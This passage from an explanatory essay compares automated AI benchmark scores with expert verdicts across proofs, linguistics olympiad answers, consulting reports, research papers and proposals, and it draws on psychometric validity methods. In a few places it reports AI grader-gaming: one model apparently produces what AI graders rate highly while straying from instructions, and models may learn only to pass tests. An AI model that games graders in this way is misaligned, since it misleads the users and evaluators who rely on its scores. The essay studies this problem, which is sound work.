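which gives an error rate of about 5%. METR's maintainers, by comparison, rejected 32% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Most of the disagreements in mathematics arose because a judge had overlooked a mistake, so the true gaps may be slightly larger than the measured ones.

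The proofs rarely included a warning that they might be wrong. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

### AI judges of university mathematics

Checking proofs by hand is slow, so researchers want AI judges to do it. On a test set from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdicts 89.3% of the time, almost as often as two human graders agreed with each other.

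The results were worse for university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 272 problems at upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level. Forty-eight people with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%. The pass rate across all five models was 67.7%.

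Seven AI judges graded the same proofs, and each passed more of them than the experts did. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two columns and the experts' pass rate.

| Judge | Proofs it passed | Flawed proofs it passed | Share of its passes that experts also passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 73% |

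DeepSeek-V3 came within five percentage points of the experts' pass rate, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed two in five of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones.

Those error rates would produce a misleading trend if they stayed the same while models improved. If 40% of a weak model's proofs were sound, DeepSeek-V3 would pass 0.4 × 0.877 + 0.6 × 0.396, or 59%, which is 19 points too many. If 95% of a strong model's proofs were sound, it would pass 85%, which is 10 points too few. The gap would shrink as the share of sound proofs rose, reach zero at about 76%, and then change sign, even though the judge had not improved at checking proofs.

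The AI judges' bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 lower, apparently because the experts accepted routine steps without a full derivation and the AI judge did not. The models' results varied even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every differential equations problem but only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems. Adding more combinatorics to a benchmark could therefore both lower the pass rate under expert grading and widen the gap, even if the models and judges stayed the same.

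### What a proof checker can settle

A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this uncertainty. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Persuasive wording and tidy formatting don't affect the result. If the program accepts the proof, an expert has almost no reason to doubt that the formal statement is true, so the gap between benchmark scores and expert judgment nearly disappears for correctness.

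The formal statement may still differ from the intended theorem. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, so a carelessly written statement can be false or easier to prove than the intended one. An expert still has to read the statement and its definitions, but that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

Requiring formal proofs can also make a score too low. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a sample from PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, according to Dekoninck and colleagues. The best publicly available formal system proved fewer than 19% of the problems in the benchmark, and a private one reached 50% that year. Formal scores at that time depended on skill in the formal language as well as in mathematics, so they understated how many problems AI could solve to a human judge's satisfaction.

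Even a proof with no errors can be hard to learn from. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared correct proofs on several other qualities. To measure conciseness, they had a language model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were about 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. An AI judge also compared pairs of proofs to see which was easier to follow and which relied less on heavy calculation.

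Across models, the rank correlation between accuracy and most of these qualities was only 0.2 to 0.4. The exception was the ability to solve a problem by a requested method, which had a correlation of 0.89 but requires a correct solution anyway.

Older and newer models from the same developers received the same problems, which allows a rough comparison over time. Higher ratings mean more concise or simpler proofs.

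| Older and newer model | Accuracy | Conciseness rating | Simplicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, V4 Pro | 47.9% → 72.0% | 1144 → 1973 | 1266 → 1306 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.7 Flash | 29.8% → 71.2% | 1117 → 463 | 1247 → 1096 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% → 93.4% | 1295 → 1944 | 1338 → 1256 |

Accuracy rose in all three pairs, but conciseness rose in two and fell sharply in the third. Under the study's rating formula, Gemini 3 Flash should have the more concise proof in about 84% of comparisons with its successor. The comparisons include only problems that both models solved, so the newer model's longer proofs are not just due to its solving harder problems.

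These ratings come from automated measures and don't show which proof a mathematician would prefer. A specialist may want a short proof, while a student needs the intermediate steps. Models can also change their style on request. A mild instruction to be brief raised the median conciseness rating by 634 points but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. A stronger one raised the rating by 1,114 points and lowered accuracy by 10.9, because models began to leave out steps that the proof needed. Lean would catch the missing steps, but it doesn't test whether a reader can find the main idea. Petrov and colleagues mention separate research on making formal proofs shorter and better organised.

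### A contest where the gap changed sign

At the International Linguistics Olympiad, secondary-school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. They must answer questions and explain the rules they found. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave the 2026 problems to AI systems before anyone outside the contest had seen them. The official jury then graded five of the systems under the same rubrics as the students, without knowing which system had written which answers.

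The automatic score combined the share of answers that matched the key exactly and the overlap in characters between the answers and the key. Explanations did not affect the score.

| System | Automatic score | Jury score | Automatic minus jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.4 | 60.5 | −4.1 |
| Best answers from four mid-sized open models | 33.5 | 20.3 | 13.2 |
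| Winning entry in the open contest | 19.8 | 5.9 | 13.9 |
| Eleventh-placed entry | 14.6 | 2.5 | 12.1 |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. But the automatic score was 12 to 14 points too high for the three weaker systems and about 4 points too low for the two stronger ones.

The weak systems earned automatic points for answers that shared some letters with the right one, but the jury gave them little for their explanations, some of which were nonsense. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost automatic points when a final form was wrong, though the jury could still reward a correct analysis. Weighting also explains part of the difference, because the jury gave harder tasks more points and the automatic score counted all tasks equally.

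All five sets of answers date from the same summer, so the contest can't show a trend. But if later systems follow the same pattern, then as a system improved from the level of the contest entries to that of Claude Opus 4.8, its automatic score would go from well above the jury's to slightly below it. An early study would find that automatic scoring rated AI too high, and a later one that it rated AI too low, even if the scoring method hadn't changed.

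Claude Opus 4.8's jury score would have earned a gold medal and fourth place among the students. Earlier research had consistently found even the leading models weak at these puzzles. The jurors still saw faults that would not be visible from the final answers alone. Gemini, for instance, gave a wrong theory of how one language forms the names of objects, then switched to the standard account of the language's colour terms when a later question directly required an account of them. Human contestants more often built one analysis that covered the whole problem.

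### Reports for clients

A program can check parts of a business report, such as a revenue figure or a required table, but the report as a whole has no single correct answer. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) combined such checks with expert grading on 70 consulting tasks. Each task had about 15 pass-or-fail checks. A former consultant from a leading firm also marked each report from 0 to 3 on its facts, reasoning, relevance, calculations and presentation, and a second expert checked the marking.

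The source files contained deliberate traps, such as tables in different units or a footnote that contradicted the main text. In one task, a single miscalculated revenue figure would have led a packaging company to commit about €4.5 billion to a faulty investment plan.

A report counted as acceptable if it passed at least 80% of the checks, averaged at least 2.5 on the expert's marks and had no zeros. OpenAI's o3-deep-research met this standard on 11 of the 70 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it on 9 each. The agents differed much more on a combined score that weighted the checks and the expert's marks equally, with o3 at 61.4, Gemini at 52.6 and Claude at 38.5. Any zero from the expert reduced a report's combined score to zero, which happened to 41.4% of Claude's reports and 10% of o3's.

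A 23-point lead in the combined score came with only two more acceptable reports. The ranking is also open to question, because the paper's discussion of alternative weightings puts the agents in the opposite order. Reports also had to pass the automated checks to count as acceptable, so these rates measure how much work met both standards. They don't measure how often experts rejected reports that had passed the checks, which is needed to calculate the conditional acceptance rate.

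The results don't show steady progress from older to newer models either. o3-deep-research, from 2025, had the highest score, but it was a dedicated research product, whereas Claude was a general model with web search. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of the kind of product.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, relies more directly on experts. According to Asthana and colleagues, experts use a detailed rubric to compare an agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score therefore includes a human baseline, since a win rate of 50% means that experts prefer the agent's work as often as the professional's. But the win rate doesn't measure whether the work is acceptable, because an agent can win when both reports are unusable or lose with a report that a client would have accepted.

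A win rate can rise while the share of usable work stays the same, for example if the agent improves only on tasks where its reports were already good enough. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring expert acceptance, because people judge whether an agent's finished freelance project would satisfy a reasonable client. To track the gap between automated scores and human judgment on either benchmark, researchers would have to run an automated grader on the same work and repeat the comparison with later models.

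Developers don't always report the same benchmarks for each new model. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The same model scored 62.7% on a puzzle benchmark with one piece of software connecting it to the test and 99.9% with another. Readers could easily mistake a change of setup between two models for a change in the gap.

### Research papers that failed review

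In research, experts may not know in advance what a good result looks like. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two machine-learning papers that were not yet public (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The papers' own authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for its experiments.

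The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The original authors wanted a method that used the model's internal workings. The agent tried several hand-designed signals, found that none helped, and concluded that the internal workings offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of those authors, called this "a huge leap", because other signals might have worked. The agent stopped after using only about 40% of its budget.

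An automated reviewer had made the same objection. AI reviews included many of the faults that the human experts later stressed, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although fixing the faults required new experiments or a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance, which matched the experts' verdict. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the assistant was recognising quality or would have rejected everything.

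Experts are inconsistent when they judge papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which a leading conference had separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The authors who graded the agents' papers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are so far below the bar that slightly more generous grading would not have changed the outcome.

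When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. That makes it less likely that a fault in the original software caused them, but the two models come from the same period, so comparing them can't show a trend. Twelve of the study's co-authors had made predictions before they saw the results. Most of those who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, but this didn't happen, and the engineering was better than they had expected. The papers failed largely for the reasons the co-authors had predicted, a lack of creativity and judgment.

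### Choosing between research ideas

Judging a proposal is even harder to automate, because no experiment has been run yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with AI safety researchers about which of two proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% for revised judgments held with strong confidence. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, all with a difference of at least two points, and estimated agreement on them is 77%. The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the close decisions that researchers face most often.

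The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, give or take about ten points. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it chose the preferred proposal in only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how closely each one answers it.

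One commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers and the model both had too few resources to judge the proposals. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 had no web search and wrote very little before deciding. More time might change both the researchers' labels and the model's choices.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on this test, though both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for agents. The test was small, so it could have missed an advantage of several points.

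OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an index of many benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Users' reactions suggest that such gains may not reflect what people want from a model, though the evidence is anecdotal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that feedback was mostly negative and that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. However, Artificial Analysis reports that the model leads a benchmark in which human graders rate interactive 3D scenes. One of users' main complaints is that the model strays from its instructions, which someone comparing finished scenes may never notice.

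Disagreement with experts could also mean that models see promising ideas that people overlook. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked models to choose the next step for projects described in 19 recent papers. The models often chose differently from the papers' authors, and they shared some of these preferences with one another. This alone doesn't show that the models chose badly, because an author's choice isn't necessarily the best one. But it suggests that a panel of several models would keep their shared biases.

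*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the models were ahead of the field. It had agents write more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to 2025, then compared them with papers people published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. The agents were fairly good at finding the topics researchers went on to study, but much weaker at turning a topic into a specific approach.

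### Does writing down the reasons help?

If experts can state their reasons in a form a program can check, developers can grade far more work and train models to meet the experts' standard. The gap might then close faster in fields such as mathematics than in research. The table shows how well the studies can test this.

| Study | Automated measure | Comparison | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
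| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct final answer | Human verdict on the proof | Unknown (models from 2025 only) |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | AI judges' marks | Human experts' marks | Unknown (one group of models) |
| Petrov and colleagues | Checked correctness | Automated measures of style | Conciseness rose in two model pairs and fell in one |
| Sánchez and colleagues | Match with the answer key | Olympiad jury's marks | Unknown (one contest in 2026) |
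| Asthana and colleagues | Pass-or-fail checks | Former consultants' marks | Unknown (three agents tested once) |
| Baig and colleagues | Model's choice of proposal | Researchers' choice | No clear trend (almost all models near chance in August 2026) |

Only the studies of proof style and research proposals include a useful range of older and newer models, and the study of proof style has no expert verdicts. So the table can't show whether the gap closes faster in one field than in another.

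Training on expert verdicts can improve a grader when there are enough of them. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small open model on human verdicts about proofs, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, close to that of much larger models. The advantage was smaller on other kinds of proofs. In software, agents now meet all of FrontierCode's written conditions for merging a patch on many of its hardest tasks, but nobody has published a blind review of those patches.

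Written criteria don't always help AI judges agree with people. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a more specific rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. Its correlation with the human marks barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and they concluded that judges largely ignore such instructions. But the human experts had graded with the more general rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one might have agreed with them less. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared an AI judge that used a rubric with a baseline judge, on pairs of research attempts that the two judges ranked in opposite orders. People sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

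Better grading also doesn't guarantee better work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study kept the same weak designs even after receiving written reviews that identified serious faults, though they had time and money left to respond. Adding a changelog entry on request is easy, but an agent told that its experiment is too narrow still has to think of a better one, which is harder.

Models can also improve in ways that automated scores don't measure. The linguistics contest's automatic score did not count explanations, yet Claude Opus 4.8 explained its answers well enough to earn a gold-medal score from the jury. DeepSeek's newer model wrote much more concise proofs than its predecessor, an improvement that an ordinary correctness benchmark would not measure.

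## Whether scores and experts measure the same thing

In the linguistics contest, the automatic scores and the jury ranked the five systems in the same order. But in the Open Proof Corpus, models with similar scores differed greatly in how many of their proofs the judges accepted. The two results suggest different explanations for the gap between scores and expert judgment.

On the *one-ability hypothesis*, tests and experts measure the same ability, but experts set a higher standard. Both rank models in the same order, and acceptance reaches any given level later than scores do. On the *two-ability hypothesis*, experts also judge something that the tests don't measure, such as the ability to write code that other people can maintain. Experts can then accept one model's work more often than another's even when the two models have equal scores.

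### Why the average gap cannot decide

The table shows four made-up models under each hypothesis. The one-ability column assumes that the quality of each model's work follows a bell curve and that the experts' pass mark is one standard deviation above the tests'. Each model is one standard deviation better than the one before it.

| Model | Passes the tests | Accepted, if there is one ability | Accepted, if there are two |
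|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 2% | 12% |
| B | 50% | 16% | 44% |
| C | 84% | 50% | 30% |
| D | 98% | 84% | 66% |
| Average | 62% | 38% | 38% |

The average gap between test scores and expert acceptance rates is 24 points under both hypotheses, about the same as METR's adjusted figure, so only the results for individual models can distinguish them. If scores and experts measure the same ability, each model's acceptance rate equals the previous model's score, so acceptance lags scores by one generation. If they measure two different abilities, experts accept more of model B's work than model C's, even though C passes far more tests.

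Even results for individual models may not reveal a second ability if developers always improve both together, because the results would look as if there were only one. Models that are strong in one ability and weak in the other are the most informative.

### The correlation after removing noise

If tests and experts measure the same ability, the correlation between their scores across models should be 1 after Spearman's correction for noise. A corrected correlation well below 1 would suggest that they measure two different abilities.

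A correlation of 1 also requires a straight-line relationship, but percentages flatten out near 0 and 100. In the table, the one-ability acceptance rates have a correlation of only 0.95 with the scores, even though the example contains no noise and no second ability. Comparing the models' ranks instead, or first converting the percentages into standard deviations, raises the correlation to 1.

METR's time horizons allow a rough version of this test. Across the five models, the horizons based on tests and those based on maintainers' decisions have a rank correlation of 0.46, or 0.80 without GPT-5. With only five models, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.95, even before any correction for noise, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

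### Equal scores, different acceptance

Educational psychologists have a more direct method, which T. Anne Cleary applied to college admissions. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for a group if it consistently predicted outcomes that were too high or too low for that group's members. She compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges, using a separate line for each group to relate Scholastic Aptitude Test scores to college results. The lines differed significantly at only one college, where the test predicted better results for Black students than they achieved. A journal published the study in 1968, and its method became standard.

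When the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, psychologists call it *differential prediction*. For AI models, the groups could be two developers, and the equation would be

acceptance = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group,

where "group" is 0 for one developer's models and 1 for the other's. If c and d are both zero, one line fits everyone. If c is −10 and d is zero, experts accept 10 points less of the second developer's work at every score. If d isn't zero, the difference between the developers changes with the score.

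Noise in the scores can create the appearance of such a difference. Suppose the true acceptance rate is always 0.6 times the true score, and the scores within each developer's group of models have a reliability of 0.8. The noise lowers the slope of each group's line from 0.6 to 0.48. If one developer's models average 70% on the tests and the other's average 50%, the weaker developer's models will seem to have an acceptance rate 2.4 percentage points lower than the stronger developer's models with the same score. A study of differential prediction therefore has to correct for noise before attributing the difference to a second ability.

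The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to a controlled one. The two models passed the tests on almost the same number of METR's issues, but GPT-5's code was of much lower quality and its time horizon was much shorter when based on review. This fits the two-ability hypothesis better than the idea that reviewers set a higher bar for a single ability.

But the evidence is thin. GPT-5 was the only OpenAI model in the study, so nobody can fit a separate line for OpenAI, and the weakness may be specific to GPT-5. Each model also had few reviews. According to the technology publication LeadDev, maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model, a spread of about 17 percentage points. Even if all five models had the same true rejection rate, chance would typically produce a spread of about 15 points in samples of this size. A study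 would need about 380 passing patches from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between them.

The contrast between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in the Open Proof Corpus more clearly suggests that finding the right number and proving it is right are partly separate abilities, at least for those two models.

### Several abilities and several graders

Tests and experts can also disagree because they grade in different ways. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates had probably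 rated their general impression of each child.

Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. For coding agents, the traits could be *function* (whether the code works) and *quality* (whether other people can maintain it), and the methods could be automated grading and review by maintainers. Each model would have four scores: test results, an automated quality score, and the maintainers' separate ratings of function and quality.

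Suppose each score has a variance of 1, with a share t from the ability being scored, a share m from the grading method, and the rest from noise. If the two abilities have a correlation of c, scores for different abilities have a correlation of tc + m when the method is the same and tc when it is different. Scores for the same ability by different methods have a correlation of t. The table gives three made-up cases.

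| What the two scores share | One ability (t = 0.7, m = 0.1, c = 1) | Two abilities (t = 0.7, m = 0.1, c = 0.4) | Mostly method (t = 0.2, m = 0.6, c = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only, such as test results and maintainers' ratings of function | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Method only, such as test results and automated quality scores | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Neither, such as test results and maintainers' ratings of quality | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

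A study that only compared test results with maintainers' ratings of function would find a correlation of 0.70 in both of the first two cases. The two cases differ in the bottom row. If there is one ability, test results predict maintainers' ratings of quality as well as their ratings of function. If there are two, the correlation with the quality ratings drops to 0.28. In the last case, automated scores correlate mainly with other automated scores, and maintainers' ratings with other maintainers' ratings, regardless of what each is supposed to measure.

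METR's data can't fill in this table, because the maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection and did not rate function and quality separately. A future study that collects both ratings should get them from different maintainers, because someone who dislikes a patch's style might also judge more harshly whether it works. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of Campbell and Fiske's method, recommends using several indicators for each trait and method so that a statistical model can separate out the noise before anyone compares the correlations.

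The closest large study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), compares benchmarks with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. Benchmarks meant to measure different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same capability did.

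Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks with an AI judge and all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared.

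Some benchmarks seemed to measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks.

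Desai and colleagues got similar results for models from before and after October 2024. But they left out benchmarks that need human graders, so the study shows how much the form of automated grading matters without showing which form's scores best match expert judgment.

### Looking for hidden abilities

*Factor analysis* estimates how many hidden abilities could account for a set of scores. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved *factors*, plus error:

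x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of scores, f its list of factors, L the weights and e the errors. If tests and experts measure one ability, both should depend on the same factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzle sets shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, and built a statistical model that takes size into account and replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. This analysis instead found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

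Kearns concludes that the general ability was largely a stand-in for size. But the S-shaped curve, which used no information about size, produced almost the same split (41% and 37%). The change of scale therefore seems to have split the factor, so the number of abilities an analysis finds can depend on how the researcher scales the scores. Kearns's model also had a lower average error than a rival method when predicting scores on new puzzle sets (1.156 compared with 1.473), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637).

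Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method on a wider set of benchmarks. One general component captured about half the variance in the scores. A second, of borderline significance, separated models good at agentic tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics, with Claude models at one end and GPT-5 at the other. METR found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also differed in code quality, so the two developers may well be strengthening different abilities. But Epoch AI's second component doesn't measure code quality, and its borderline significance makes it weak support for this explanation.

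The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier factor study found three factors and another found only one, and it suggests that the tests in such studies may not cover all the abilities that matter. Factor analysis can find an ability only if some of the scores depend on it. If no benchmark in the data grades maintainability, it won't appear as a factor, however much experts care about it.

Researchers would therefore have to include expert verdicts in the data. They could adapt a method from Desai and colleagues, who compared giving each model a single ability estimate for a pair of benchmarks with giving it a separate estimate for each, and checked which better predicted answers they had held back. Accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Separate estimates raised it by only 0.011 for reasoning and knowledge, but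 by 0.062 for refusal and *over-refusal* (declining harmless requests), because models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The same comparison on test results and maintainers' verdicts for the same issues would show whether a second ability improves the predictions.

### Strong correlations across models, weak ones across tasks

A benchmark can predict very well which model experts prefer but poorly which pieces of work they accept, partly because the models compared vary so widely. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories), but it warns that models released far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so test scores would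 correlate with expert verdicts across that range even if the experts looked only at the documentation.

Within one model, the release date is the same for every task, and this source of agreement disappears. What remains is whether the patches that pass are the ones experts accept. Suppose a model passes a share p of its tasks, and experts accept a share q of the passing patches and none of the others. The correlation between test results and expert verdicts across the model's tasks is then

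√(q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)).

The table keeps q at 0.4 for every model.

| Share of tasks that pass | Share that experts accept | Correlation across the model's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.34 |
| 95% | 38% | 0.18 |

The correlation between scores and expert acceptance is perfect across the four models but only 0.18 across the best model's tasks. Almost all of that model's patches pass, so passing does little to distinguish the good ones from the bad. Experts accept the same share of passing patches for all four models, so the tests have not become worse. A company could rely on the scores to choose between these models, but a maintainer reviewing a passing patch would still expect to reject it more often than not.

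The perfect correlation across models doesn't prove the one-ability hypothesis either. For instance, every model in the table could have the same trouble with documentation. The tests wouldn't measure that ability at all, but the ranking would stay the same until one developer's models got better at it.

### Deciding what the score should mean

Correlations can show that two measures disagree, but not what they ought to measure. Many benchmark designers leave this unclear. In Bean and colleagues' review of papers published up to 2024, about 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The table shows how many papers took other steps that would help readers judge a score.

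| Step | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

These figures involve some judgment, since pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). They also predate many current agent benchmarks.

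Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that benchmark designers should start with a theory in the form of a *nomological network*, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl. This is a map of constructs and the relationships researchers expect between them. The designer first specifies which narrow tasks make up an ability and how that ability should relate to others, then builds a benchmark for each task and checks whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. If they don't, the designer revises either the benchmarks or the theory.

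Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and causes differences in the scores. That is hard to establish for something like reasoning in a language model. Messick and the measurement theorist Michael Kane ask whether evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben thinks their approach does too little to help designers work out what a complex ability is.

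Borsboom objects that even large correlations are not enough to establish what a test measures. Freiesleben accepts that a good fit with the theory doesn't prove a cause, but considers it partial support for describing models in these terms. Language models also have a practical advantage, because researchers can give one model hundreds of tests, which few human volunteers would sit through.

For code, a network might include the prediction that maintainability correlates strongly with how quickly another developer can modify the code and only weakly with success in programming contests. Maintainers' verdicts would be more credible as a measure of maintainability if they fitted these predictions, and less credible if they mostly followed the reviewer's taste in formatting. Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmark first when theory and data conflict, because benchmark design is still immature.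 That advice is less useful when tests and experts disagree, since either could be wrong.

### Is prediction enough?

Someone choosing a coding agent may not care whether a test suite measures the same ability that a maintainer judges. Like Cronbach and Meehl's block-moving test, a test suite that predicts acceptance is useful either way, as long as the relationship between score and acceptance holds.

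Alaa and colleagues use a depression questionnaire to show why prediction may not be enough. A questionnaire that focused on sleep and appetite but neglected low mood might still predict which patients had depression, because the symptoms tend to occur together. But it would be an inadequate measure of depression, and if doctors used it to judge treatments, a sleeping pill could improve patients' scores without making them less depressed.

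Training a model to do well on a benchmark can break the relationship in the same way. Suppose the expert acceptance rate has always been 40% of the benchmark score, so a model that scores 60% has an acceptance rate of 24%. A developer then trains the model to pass more tests, raising its score to 80%. If the training improves the model's work in general, acceptance rises to 32%, as predicted. If the model has only learned to pass the tests, acceptance stays at 24%, and a buyer who relies on the old relationship overestimates the acceptance rate by 8 percentage points.

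Even the predicted direction can be wrong. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score, their substitute for human judgment, rose at first and later declined, so extending the early trend would have missed the decline.

How often this happens depends on why models' abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them only because developers work on each one. In the deep world, training towards a benchmark would do little harm to its predictions. In the contingent world, acceptance would keep up with scores only if developers also worked on whatever the tests leave out. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the difference between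 Claude and other models, and in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data.

Cleary's method could test the objection directly. A research group could train two copies of the same model, one towards a benchmark's tests and the other on general coding work, and have maintainers review patches from both without knowing which copy wrote them. If the copies had equal scores but maintainers accepted fewer of the first copy's patches, the benchmark would no longer predict acceptance for models trained on it. Public models can't be compared this cleanly because developers rarely disclose how closely their training resembled the test.
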